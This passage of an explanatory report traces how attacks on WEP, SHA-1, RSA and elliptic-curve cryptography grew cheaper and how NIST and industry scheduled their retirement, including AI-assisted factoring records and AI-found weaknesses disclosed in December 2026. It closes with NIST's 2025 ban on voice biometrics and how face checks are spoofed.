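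By 2007, breaking WEP took far fewer packets. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *Breaking WEP in Under a Minute*, quotes the results of Tews and colleagues, who could recover a 104-bit key half the time from fewer than 40,000 packets and 95% of the time from 85,000. ITPro's *Wireless security cracked in a minute* reports that earlier attacks had taken about 40 minutes.

If the 2001 attack needed 5 million packets, the requirement fell by a factor of 125 in a little under six years. That is about seven halvings, or one every ten months. The result depends on the quality bar, which here is the chance of success. Comparing the 2001 figure with the 85,000 packets needed for 95% success gives a halving time of about a year.

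The requirement also fell less evenly than the average implies. Tews and colleagues improved on the best earlier attack by more than a factor of ten, so that attack must have needed over 400,000 packets. At the start of 2007, a forecaster would have seen fewer than four halvings since 2001, or at most one every 18 months, and would have expected the next tenfold fall to take about five years, but their paper achieved it within months.

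Progress then slowed. *Smashing WEP in A Passive Attack*, which draws on its authors' theoretical work from 2011, reports a 50% chance of success with 22,500 packets. The number of packets needed had not halved again in at least four years. By then this hardly mattered, because the attack took less than five seconds on an ordinary PC.

A replacement, Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), had been available since 2003, but WEP was still the most widely used protection for wireless networks in 2007, according to the notice for a talk by Tews (2007), *Breaking WEP in less than 60 Seconds*. The payment card industry let its members keep existing WEP networks until 30 June 2010, almost nine years after the first attack. Homes and small businesses had no such deadline, and nobody had the authority to make them switch. Each owner had to learn of the problem and then change the settings or buy new equipment.

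### Hash functions and security strength

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash, which serves as a fingerprint of the message. A collision is a pair of different messages with the same hash.

Collisions matter for digital signatures because signing software signs a message's hash instead of the whole message. An attacker who has prepared two contracts with the same hash can ask someone to sign the harmless one, and the signature will also be valid for the other. The attacker has to prepare both documents, so a collision attack does not help to match a document that someone else has already written.

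Cryptographers measure the difficulty of an attack in bits of security strength. A strength of n bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^n operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. SHA-1 produces 160-bit hashes, but its strength against collisions, in which two messages have the same hash, is only about 80 bits, unless someone finds a shortcut. After hashing k messages, an attacker has about k²/2 pairs to compare, and each pair has a 1 in 2^160 chance of matching. A match therefore becomes likely once k reaches about 2^80.

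### From a theoretical attack to a real collision

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal rules for cryptography, published SHA-1 in 1995. In August 2004, before anyone had broken the full algorithm, NIST said it planned to phase out SHA-1 by 2010 because of advances in technology. According to FCW's *Hashing out encryption* (2005), a NIST manager named Burr said there was "not much reason to suspect" that anyone would break it soon.

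Soon afterwards, a team led by Xiaoyun Wang announced an attack that would take 2^69 operations instead of 2^80, then reduced that to 2^63. Nobody had yet found a collision, but NIST (2006) accepted the attack as valid and considered 2^63 operations feasible for an attacker with large resources. It told federal agencies to stop relying on new SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010.

The next warning, in 2009, was based on an incorrect analysis. Researchers claimed an attack that would take only 2^52 operations, and Schneier wrote in *Ever Better Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1* that if they were right, a collision should follow within the year. The best attack of 2013 still took an estimated 2^61 operations.

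The first collision came on 15 January 2017, more than eleven years after Wang's attack, according to Karpman (2018) in *Finding collisions for SHA-1*. In *The first collision for full SHA-1*, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) report using about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics card time, spread across many machines, to produce two PDF files that have the same hash but display different contents.

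In all, the attack took the equivalent of about 2^63.1 SHA-1 operations, over four times the 2013 estimate. Stevens and colleagues explain that the estimate left out the inefficiency of graphics cards and of running the search across several data centres. One part of the attack was also much more complicated to build than earlier papers had suggested. A published estimate can therefore be too low even when the method behind it is sound.

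Leurent and Peyrin (2020), in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, carried out a more dangerous attack, called a chosen-prefix collision. The 2017 attack required both files to start with the same data, but this one lets the attacker choose two different beginnings, such as two people's names. Leurent and Peyrin created two encryption keys with different identities so that a signature vouching for one was also valid for the other. Someone could have used this to impersonate another person.

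### The 2012 forecast and the actual costs

In October 2012, Schneier, in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, published a forecast by Jesse Walker of Intel. Walker needed only a few steps:

1. One SHA-1 operation takes about 2^14 processor cycles, and the attack needs 2^60 operations, so a collision takes 2^74 cycles.
2. A server provides about 2^61 cycles a year, so the attack takes 2^13, or 8,192, server-years.
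3. Amazon rents out a server for about $350 a year, which puts the cost at about $2.77 million in 2012.
4. Servers double in speed every 18 months and the rent stays the same, so the cost halves every 18 months.

Walker concluded that a criminal syndicate could afford a collision by 2018, and that a university research project could by 2021. The table compares his forecast with later figures. The forecasts for 2017 and 2020 are interpolated from his assumptions.

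| Year | Walker's forecast | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000, estimated before anyone found a collision |
| 2017 | about $275,000 | $110,000 or $560,000 for the main phase of the first collision, depending on the rental price |
| 2020 | about $69,000 | $11,000 for a collision, $45,000 for a chosen-prefix collision |

The lower 2017 figure uses Amazon's "spot" price, a discount rate that suits an attacker who can wait for cheap capacity. Stevens and colleagues ran the search on Google's machines, so both figures are estimates of what renting the equipment would have cost. Leurent and Peyrin did rent theirs, and paid $75,000 for the chosen-prefix collision because prices were higher then and they lost some time preparing the attack.

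Walker's price forecast was about right for 2017 and roughly six times too high for 2020. His dates were more accurate. The first collision came a year before he expected criminals to be able to afford one, and academics paid for their own attack a year before he expected a university to manage it.

Some of this accuracy was luck, because the forecast's errors roughly cancelled out. Walker assumed that each SHA-1 operation took 2^14, or 16,384, processor cycles. Stevens and colleagues measured about 10 million operations a second on one 2.3 GHz core, or roughly 220 cycles each, so Walker's figure was more than 70 times the measured one. Within hours, a reader commenting on Schneier's post pointed out much of this error. Another objected that Amazon's cheap server was about a tenth as powerful as the one in the calculation. The real attack also took over eight times as many operations as Walker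 assumed. Together, these last two errors made the forecast too low by a factor of about 86.

The forecast also left out improvements in the attack itself, as Walker acknowledged. These improvements had a large effect between 2017 and 2020. The 2017 team was lucky, because the main phase would take about 2.5 times as long on average. The expected cost of that phase at spot prices was therefore about $275,000, compared with $11,000 for a whole collision three years later. That is a 25-fold fall, or a halving about every eight months.

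Leurent and Peyrin's better methods reduced the expected work on the same type of graphics card from 2^64.7 to 2^61.2 operations, a factor of about 11. Cheaper computing contributed only a little more than a factor of two. A forecaster who tracked only the price of computing would have missed most of the decline. Similarly, an estimate of how long a data barrier will last has to account for better learning methods as well as more pooled data.

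### NIST's labels and the retirement of SHA-1

Barker and Roginsky (2011), in *Transitions*, set out NIST's schedule for retiring ageing algorithms. They gave each algorithm a label for each of its uses, so that it could be forbidden for one purpose and allowed for another. NIST has revised the definitions slightly since then, and a 2024 draft uses four labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Approved for use if people follow NIST's guidance |
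| Deprecated | Usable, but with a security risk that the owner of the data must consider |
| Disallowed | Forbidden for the stated purpose |
| Legacy use | Allowed only for data that someone has already protected, for example to check an old signature |

The 2011 schedule had another label, "restricted", for deprecated algorithms with extra conditions on their use. It applied to two-key Triple DES, an older cipher whose strength falls as an attacker collects more pairs of original and encrypted blocks made with the same key. With 2^n pairs, the strength is 120 − n bits, so 2^40 pairs reduce it to 80 bits.

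From 2011 to 2015, NIST let agencies encrypt no more than 2^20 blocks, about 8 megabytes, with any one key, which kept the encryption's strength at 100 bits or more. The limit was in effect a deliberate data barrier, and NIST could calculate how much protection it gave. No comparable formula exists for voices or faces, and people can't replace their voice like an encryption key once too much of it has been recorded.

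SHA-1 moved through the labels at different times for different uses:

| Use of SHA-1 | Acceptable | Deprecated | Final status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating digital signatures | through 2010 | 2011 to 2013 | disallowed from 2014, with some exceptions |
| Checking digital signatures | through 2010 | never | legacy use from 2011 |
| Protecting new data in other ways | until the planned 2024 revision | through 2030 | disallowed from 2031 |
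| Processing data already protected in other ways | through 2030 | never | legacy use from 2031 |

The last two rows follow Barker and Roginsky's 2024 draft, *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*. The "other ways" include message authentication codes, which let two people who share a secret key check that nobody has altered a message. These codes do not depend on collisions being hard to find, so the 2005 attack did not seem to affect them. The 2019 edition still listed SHA-1 as acceptable for such purposes and allowed a few exceptions to the ban on new signatures.

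The first row shows a three-year delay. In March 2006, NIST told agencies they must use the newer SHA-2 algorithms for signatures after 2010. In the 2011 schedule, Barker and Roginsky extended the deadline for 80-bit signatures to the end of 2013. They explained that researchers had been slower than expected to break RSA keys, the other component of many signatures, and that some widely used protocols still required the shorter keys.

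This was a reason to keep the old keys longer, but a weak reason to keep SHA-1. Barker and Roginsky acknowledged the reported attacks on SHA-1 but treated its strength as 80 bits "for the purpose of discussion". In 2006, NIST had accepted an attack that reduced the strength to about 63 bits, roughly 130,000 times less work for an attacker. The extension did no known harm, since the first public collision came three years after it ended.

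In December 2022, NIST set 31 December 2030 as the end date for the remaining uses of SHA-1, citing increasingly severe attacks and naming the work of Leurent and Peyrin. After that date, the US government will not buy cryptographic modules that still use SHA-1. NIST urged companies to submit replacement modules early, because a backlog often forms before a deadline.

If NIST keeps to this date, the retirement will have taken 26 years from the first announcement. Some people may still need SHA-1 after that to process old data. Under the 2024 draft, which is stricter about this than earlier versions, software designers should by default trust such data no more than unprotected data. This addresses the risk that someone forges a signature today and claims it dates from when SHA-1 was acceptable.

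### Why the schedule worked, and why it was slow

Public estimates of attack costs gave opponents of delay a strong argument. In October 2015, browser makers and the companies that issue website certificates (signed files that confirm a website's identity) were about to vote on whether to allow new SHA-1 certificates for another year. Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin (2015), in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, had just broken a central component of SHA-1 and used the result to estimate that a full collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000. They urged the industry to reject the extension, and its sponsors withdrew it almost immediately.

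Certificate companies stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2017, as SecurityWeek reports, only two weeks before Stevens and colleagues found their collision. If the deadline had been extended by another year, the companies would have been issuing certificates that a well-funded attacker could forge.

A replacement was also ready, as NIST had already approved the SHA-2 algorithms when it announced its first end date for SHA-1 in 2004. But many computers that received signatures could not yet check SHA-2 ones, and in 2006 NIST called this the main obstacle to switching. An organisation that switched early risked sending signatures that others could not check, so each had a reason to wait for the rest. A common deadline helps because everyone can prepare for the same date.

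NIST could set such a date, but its rules bind only federal agencies. Netcraft's *NIST continues using SHA-1 algorithm after banning it* found that NIST itself had obtained a SHA-1 certificate in January 2014, just after its own ban took effect. More than 92% of all certificates issued that year also used SHA-1. Browser makers had more influence, because website owners have to replace certificates that visitors' browsers stop accepting. WEP also had published attacks and a replacement, but nobody could force the owners of old routers to switch in this way.

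Stevens and colleagues attribute much of the delay to the lack of an actual collision. For over a decade, companies could regard the attack as impractical, while the cost of replacing SHA-1 was immediate. Leurent and Peyrin add that ordinary collisions are hard to use against real systems. Some old equipment was also difficult to update. In 2017, up to 10% of credit card payment systems still relied on SHA-1 certificates. Software that still accepts SHA-1 can be at risk even if it rarely uses it, because an attacker who controls the connection may be able to make both sides fall back to SHA-1.

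Experts also disagreed about how urgently SHA-1 needed replacing in its remaining uses. Leurent and Peyrin concluded that SHA-1 signatures offer "virtually no security in practice". Gutmann (2020), in *Recent improvements on SHA-1 attacks*, replied that this holds only where the attacker has two months and tens of thousands of dollars to prepare a forgery. An attacker usually has that much time to forge a certificate, which may stay valid for years, but not to forge a signature that two computers exchange while connecting. Gutmann's objection supports NIST's practice of setting separate dates for separate uses, though the time and money required will keep falling.

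Published costs also cover only the attacks that researchers have disclosed. In May 2012, security experts found spy software called Flame on computers in the Middle East. It had spread through a forged Microsoft signature, which its makers obtained with a chosen-prefix attack on MD5, an older hash function. Researchers had published attacks of this kind years earlier, but Flame's makers had secretly developed their own version. The public record therefore gives an upper limit on what an attack costs, so an end date needs some margin for attackers with a cheaper, undisclosed method.

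## Public-key encryption: how the 2035 deadline moved forward

In 2024, NIST planned to end federal use of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most internet traffic, by 2035. By 2026, the US government had set earlier dates for its most sensitive systems, and the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI planned to finish moving their systems to newer algorithms by mid-2027. Like SHA-1, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography rely on the difficulty of a computation rather than a shortage of data. The case matters for forecasting because some of the change in deadlines followed discoveries that no published trend had pointed to.

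### What RSA and elliptic curves protect

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that share no secret agree on a key for encrypting their traffic, a step called key establishment. It also produces the digital signatures on website certificates and software updates. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds those primes can work out the private key. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a number k, and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself k times. Computing the point from k is easy, but no published method recovers k from the point in a practical time on an ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly with Shor's algorithm, but nobody is known to have built one.

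Attackers can still prepare for such a machine by recording encrypted traffic now and decrypting it later. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA, the US codebreaking agency, believes adversaries are already doing this. Suppose a hospital sends a file in 2026 that should stay private until 2046, and a quantum computer arrives in 2036. Replacing the hospital's encryption in 2035 would protect later files but not that one, because the attacker already has a copy. Mosca's inequality, a planning rule, therefore includes how long data must stay secret as well as how long the replacement takes.

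Nobody can withdraw recorded traffic once its protection weakens, just as nobody can withdraw a voice recording posted online. Signatures carry less of this risk because a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery. Replacing a signature algorithm shortly before such a machine exists is therefore mostly good enough, provided people stop trusting the old signatures.

### The timetable up to October 2026

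NIST approved three replacement standards in August 2024: ML-KEM for key establishment, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. These algorithms are post-quantum, meaning they run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones.

In *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (November 2024), Moody, Perlner and colleagues published NIST's draft timetable for retiring the old algorithms. They took the 2035 target from an earlier presidential memorandum, which aimed to remove as much of the quantum risk as was feasible by then. Eleven years is near the low end of the 10 to 20 years that, by their account, a new standard has historically taken to reach full use.

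The draft relaxed one date. NIST had planned to disallow public-key algorithms with 112 bits of security strength, such as RSA with 2,048-bit keys, from the start of 2031. Moody and colleagues proposed only to deprecate them, which in NIST's terms means owners may keep using them at some risk. Organisations could then move directly to post-quantum algorithms without first switching to longer RSA keys.

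President Trump's Executive Order 14412, signed in June 2026, set earlier dates for some systems. It covers federal "high value assets" and "high impact systems", broadly those where a breach would do the most damage (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). These systems must use post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. The extra year for signatures fits the difference in risk, because each month of delay in key establishment adds to the traffic an attacker can store.

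Matishak and Martin report that under the order, agencies still had until 2035 to finish the full migration, and only the most sensitive systems had to move sooner. Some news reports instead describe the order as moving the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft all set 2029 as the target for completing their own migrations, earlier than the government's date. Coker also reports a warning from Microsoft and others that a quantum computer able to break this encryption could appear within five years. These targets show that planners were shortening their timetables because of progress in quantum computing before anyone publicly mentioned weaknesses found by AI.

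NIST published its final timetable on 27 October 2026, in Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the timetable deprecates quantum-vulnerable cryptography after 2030 and disallows it after 2035. The end date was the same as in the draft, but Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) points out that deprecation now applied to RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size. The table compares the two versions. The draft's dates for signatures come from a copy of its table in a document from NAESB, a North American energy standards board.

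| Strength of the RSA or elliptic-curve key | Draft, November 2024 | Final report, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 112 bits, such as 2,048-bit RSA | deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| 128 bits or more, such as 3,072-bit RSA or the curve P-256 | disallowed after 2035 | deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |

Under the final report, a federal agency could still use 3,072-bit RSA in 2033 in a system outside the executive order, but it would have to accept the risk. From 2036, it could not use RSA or elliptic curves to protect new data at all.

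The timetable does not phase out shared-key encryption or most hash functions. Known quantum attacks weaken these much less than public-key encryption, and NIST expects those with at least 128 bits of strength to remain adequate.

Agencies were poorly prepared even for the later dates. EconoTimes cites a 6 October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. None of the 24 agencies examined had fully carried out the three preparatory practices the auditors checked. Some lacked staff who understood cryptography, and some had incomplete lists of the systems that used it.

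### New records for factoring RSA numbers

Meanwhile, ordinary computers were getting better at breaking short RSA keys. Researchers track this progress by factoring public challenge numbers, each the product of two primes. A team factored a 768-bit number in December 2009, and in February 2020 the record reached 829 bits, where it stayed for more than six years.

It then fell twice in September 2026. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with help from its coding agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September using Claude. The agents adapted open-source software to run on graphics processors, and Lu and Weis used otherwise idle machines.

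The best published method for factoring large numbers is the number field sieve. For a number n, its work grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.92 · (ln n)^(1/3) · (ln ln n)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring an 896-bit number takes about 7 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much as an 896-bit one. These ratios are rough because the formula ignores memory and other practical limits. But the last record needed only spare capacity, so a factor of 30 adds little protection. Weis concluded that many organisations with data centres full of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys.

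By the same formula, breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about a billion times as much work as breaking a 1,024-bit key, so faster hardware and better software will not make it feasible soon. That would require a quantum computer or a better method of factoring.

A forecast based on the earlier records would have greatly underestimated the pace of progress. From 2009 to 2020 the record rose by about 6 bits a year. At that pace, someone would have factored an 896-bit number in about 2031 and a 1,024-bit number in about 2052. The record had probably stood still after 2020 because few people were willing to put in the effort and computing time, and coding agents reduced the effort needed. Extra attention may also explain some of the gains in data efficiency that Dorner measured.

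The new records posed little risk to federal agencies that followed NIST's schedule. A 1,024-bit RSA key has about 80 bits of strength, and NIST stopped allowing new signatures at that strength after 2013. The records matter mainly for old equipment whose owners never replaced the keys.

### The announcements of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography", but they asked industry to upgrade quickly.

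The same day, NSA told owners of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. It also told them to find and remove several methods not approved for such systems, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not describe these methods as broken. The guidance suggests that longer versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, could serve as a stopgap.

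Eight large technology companies backed the call for faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026), mathematical cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti said such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

NIST followed with a short statement on 3 December, 37 days after publishing its final report. NIST (2026) urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned migration and called for a reassessment of how long the old algorithms would remain adequate. It also promised a more aggressive timetable for retiring them.

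On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and are not programming mistakes that a software update could fix. The companies agreed with the government that there was no immediate threat to the public, and said that NIST's post-quantum standards were not affected. They had reported the findings to the government and were withholding their methods.

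Both companies also moved up their own migrations, from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. This is probably the best public evidence of how seriously people who know the findings take them. It is indirect, though, because AI companies hold unusually valuable secrets and have the staff and money to migrate faster than most organizations.

Others brought their plans forward too. Google announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop accepting certificate authorities' keys that use the curve P-256 (Johnson, 2026, *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration*). Visitors to affected websites will see a full-page warning. Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates, announced in *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) that it was speeding up its work and hoped to offer post-quantum certificates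 in early February 2027.

Google gave certificate authorities a little over three months' public notice, whereas they had kept issuing SHA-1 certificates for more than ten years after Wang's attack.

### What the undisclosed findings might be

Neither the government nor the companies named the affected algorithms, so experts tried to infer them. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their guesses. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, looked at which algorithms NSA's guidance singled out. He inferred that the finding might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken.

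NSA's acceptance of 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap and Google's decision to single out P-256 both fit Valsorda's guess better than Prince's advice. But this evidence is not conclusive, because an agency might recommend a weakened algorithm for a short time if it had nothing better for old equipment.

As Schneier noted, cryptographers also use "broken" in a special sense, for an algorithm with a known attack that takes less work than it was designed to withstand, even if nobody could carry out the attack. P-256 is supposed to have 128 bits of strength, so an attack that took 2^100 operations would break it in this sense, but would still need more than a hundred billion times as many operations as the first SHA-1 collision. An attack that took 2^70 operations would be within reach of a wealthy government.

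If an attack ran on ordinary computers, someone who had stored years of encrypted messages would no longer have to wait for a quantum computer to read them. They could start decrypting the most valuable messages as soon as they could afford the attack.

Several experts warned against overreacting. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to move quickly. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the migration a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. Soghoian fears that organisations will rush the change without the kind of planning and testing that went into correcting dates in old software before the year 2000. A failed upgrade can shut down an important system immediately, while attackers might need years before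 they could exploit the weakness it was meant to remove.

### Anthropic's separate papers on lattices

Two days before the government's warning, Anthropic published research on different algorithms. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum standards, rely on hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that could in theory solve the underlying problem faster than any earlier method.

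The improvement does not help against the standards as people use them. A method can be faster for extremely large problems but slower at practical sizes, and this one is far slower than known attacks at the sizes in the standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated that it would take at least roughly 2^1000 quantum operations, a number 302 digits long. For comparison, the first SHA-1 collision took about 2^63 ordinary operations.

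Anthropic said the result made it somewhat less confident in this kind of mathematics over the long run, and the panel thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack. Three other papers Anthropic released the same day increased confidence in a slower alternative. NIST has also chosen HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM.

The announcements came so close together that some early reports conflated them. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presented NSA's warning as following from the lattice research. Matishak and Martin more cautiously noted that NSA had left the lattice standards unchanged and that it was unclear whether its warning referred to that research. NIST added to the confusion on 3 December when, after reviewing Anthropic's reported research, it expressed confidence in the new standards but did not clearly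 address the private disclosures. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

Someone who mistakenly thought the government was worried about the new standards might delay adopting them, even though the undisclosed weaknesses are a reason to leave the old algorithms sooner.

An organisation that doubts both the old and the new algorithms can combine one of each in a hybrid. In a typical design, two computers establish one secret, Z, with elliptic curves and another, T, with ML-KEM. They join the two into a single string and derive the encryption key from it. An attacker who learns Z but not T still cannot compute the key, so the traffic should stay private as long as either algorithm remains secure. Moody and colleagues warned in their 2024 draft that hybrids add complexity, which can introduce new mistakes, and usually require a second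 migration to remove the old algorithm. In December 2026 Google recommended hybrid key establishment to website owners anyway.

### Trends and unexpected discoveries

The 2035 target made sense if the main danger was a quantum computer that engineers would build gradually. Planners could track hardware progress and bring the date forward as it improved, which is roughly what happened up to October 2026. The weaknesses announced in December were not visible in any such trend. Factoring records measure how well people carry out known methods, and quantum hardware matters only for quantum attacks, so planners could not have used either to predict that an AI model was about to find a new weakness in the mathematics.

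Walker's forecast for SHA-1 likewise left out improvements in the attack. A planner can allow for such surprises without predicting any particular one. A small annual risk can become a large one over a long schedule. If an algorithm had a 3% chance each year (a made-up figure) of a serious unexpected discovery, the chance of at least one over the eleven years from 2024 to 2035 would be 1 − 0.97^11, or about 28%.

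The real figure is hard to estimate. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, told Johnson that every round of NIST's evaluation had eliminated at least one candidate because of a newly discovered flaw. That rate would be too high for RSA and elliptic curves, which had survived decades of study. But a rate based on those decades may now be too low, because human mathematicians did nearly all of that work and AI models can search for weaknesses much faster.

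Outsiders may also learn less about new attacks. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and first access to the findings. Secrecy gives organisations time to migrate before attackers learn the method, but it also leaves most of them without the estimates of attack costs that helped end the use of SHA-1. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

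The December announcements changed the schedule because replacing RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms takes years, and organisations that waited for a public demonstration of an attack would start after attackers already had a working method. The announcements did not show that anyone could read traffic protected by these algorithms.

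## Voice and face as passwords: what NIST banned and what it kept

In July 2025, NIST stopped allowing federal agencies to log people in to online services by their voice. It kept face recognition, but required agencies to use software that checks for fakes. The voice ban came about seven years after researchers first cloned voices from a few seconds of speech, and neither of the two drafts NIST published for comment included it. Banks don't have to follow the ban, and it may not cover telephone calls, where voice login is usually used.

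### How a bank recognises a caller

To enrol a customer, a bank records some of their speech and reduces it to a template, a vector like those researchers use to score how similar a cloned voice is to the original. When a caller later claims to be that customer, the software compares the caller's voice with the template and accepts the caller if the similarity score is above a threshold.

Software from the company Pindrop could enrol a customer from 5 to 10 seconds of speech and later recognise the voice in less than a second, according to Biometric Update's *Voice’s promise for replacing passwords with biometrics unique, Pindrop execs argue* (2021). Call centres first use other signals to narrow down who is calling, so the software only has to compare the voice with one template.

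Raising the match threshold lets in fewer strangers (false matches) but turns away more real customers (false non-matches). For any biometric login, NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. But testers measure false matches with "zero-effort" impostors, who use their own face or voice and don't try to imitate anyone. The rate therefore measures how often a stranger resembles the customer by chance, and is almost no help in predicting how often a clone would succeed.

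Voice login relied on a data barrier to stop deliberate imitation. If a bank asked for a fixed phrase, a fraudster needed a recording of the customer saying it. If the bank analysed ordinary conversation, a fraudster could not answer its questions with a few old recordings. A cloning program gets around both obstacles because it can produce any sentence in the customer's voice from no more speech than the bank needed for enrolment.

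By early 2023, journalists had shown that AI-generated voices could fool real systems. EPIC (2023), a privacy research group, described two cases in joint comments to NIST with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Journalist Joseph Cox had used an AI-generated voice to get into his own bank account, and another journalist had fooled an Australian government agency's voice check. ABA Banking Journal reports a University of Waterloo study in which cloned voices got past voice login systems, including those of Amazon and Microsoft, in six attempts. NIST's limits on failed attempts would barely have slowed such an attack, since after five failures they require a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further try.

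### Two drafts without a ban

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) bans voice matching in a single sentence of NIST Special Publication 800-63B-4, the part that covers logging in: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used". NIST uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

Neither the first draft of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2022) nor the second (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2024) had singled out voice. The table shows how the rules on biometrics changed.

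| Rule | December 2022 draft | August 2024 draft | July 2025 final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing voices | allowed | allowed | banned |
| Software to detect fakes shown to the sensor | recommended | recommended | required for faces, recommended for fingerprints and irises |
| Recommended limit on fakes that get through | 10% for each type of attack | under 15% | under 7% |
| Checking that the camera or other sensor is genuine | required | recommended | recommended |

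NIST must have decided on the voice ban fairly late. The second comment period closed on 7 October 2024, and NIST's editorial board approved the final text on 30 May 2025. FedScoop reports that about 2,000 comments on the second draft led to changes in the final version, but it is unclear whether any of those comments prompted the ban.

EPIC and the ACLU had asked for something similar two years earlier, in comments on the companion volume on identity proofing, which covers how an agency first establishes who someone is. They urged NIST to advise agencies against voice biometrics and to move away from repeated remote collection of biometric data in general. Instead, they wanted checks that run on a person's own device, and in-person or live help from staff.

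NIST's final rules ban voice as a way to log in, while EPIC and the ACLU had asked only for advice against it. The rules on faces are weaker than the two groups wanted. NIST recommends comparing faces on the user's device because an attack on a central system could affect many more people, but it still allows central comparison. It also requires agencies to offer a login method that uses no biometrics.

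### Why NIST treated voices and faces differently

Temoshok and colleagues give several reasons for limiting biometrics of every kind:

- The false match rate does not account for deliberate impersonation.
- A biometric comparison gives a probability, whereas a password is either right or wrong.
- Biometric characteristics are not secret. Anyone can photograph a face, for example.
- Few systems can cancel and replace a stolen template as they would a stolen password.
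- Storing biometric data centrally creates privacy risks.

All of these apply to faces as well as voices, and the list of changes at the end of the document mentions the voice ban without explaining it. The amount of source material an attacker needs doesn't explain the difference either, since one photograph is enough to clone a face.

A better explanation may be that an agency can check more about how it receives a picture than about how it receives a voice. A phone can capture the face with its own camera and send signed data about its hardware. A bank listening on an ordinary telephone line has no comparable way to tell whether the sound came from a person or a computer. But this can't be the whole reason, because NIST's ban also covers software that compares voices on the user's own device.

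The ban on voice probably also caused little disruption for agencies. EPIC and the ACLU noted in 2023 that most federal identity proofing did not use voice, although the immigration agency ICE used it for regular check-ins with migrants. Many more services depended on faces, so banning their use would have been much more disruptive.

For either method, NIST allows a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone or a security key. Someone with a perfect clone of a face would still need that device. A voice login that accepts calls from any phone lacks this protection.

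### Presented fakes and injected video

Attackers can fool a face check in two ways. In a presentation attack, they show a fake to the real camera, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video on a screen. In an injection attack, they bypass the camera and feed a prepared video into the software, often through a program that shows up on the device as a camera. Software that checks for mask edges or screen glare can miss an injected video, because no mask or screen was in front of the camera.

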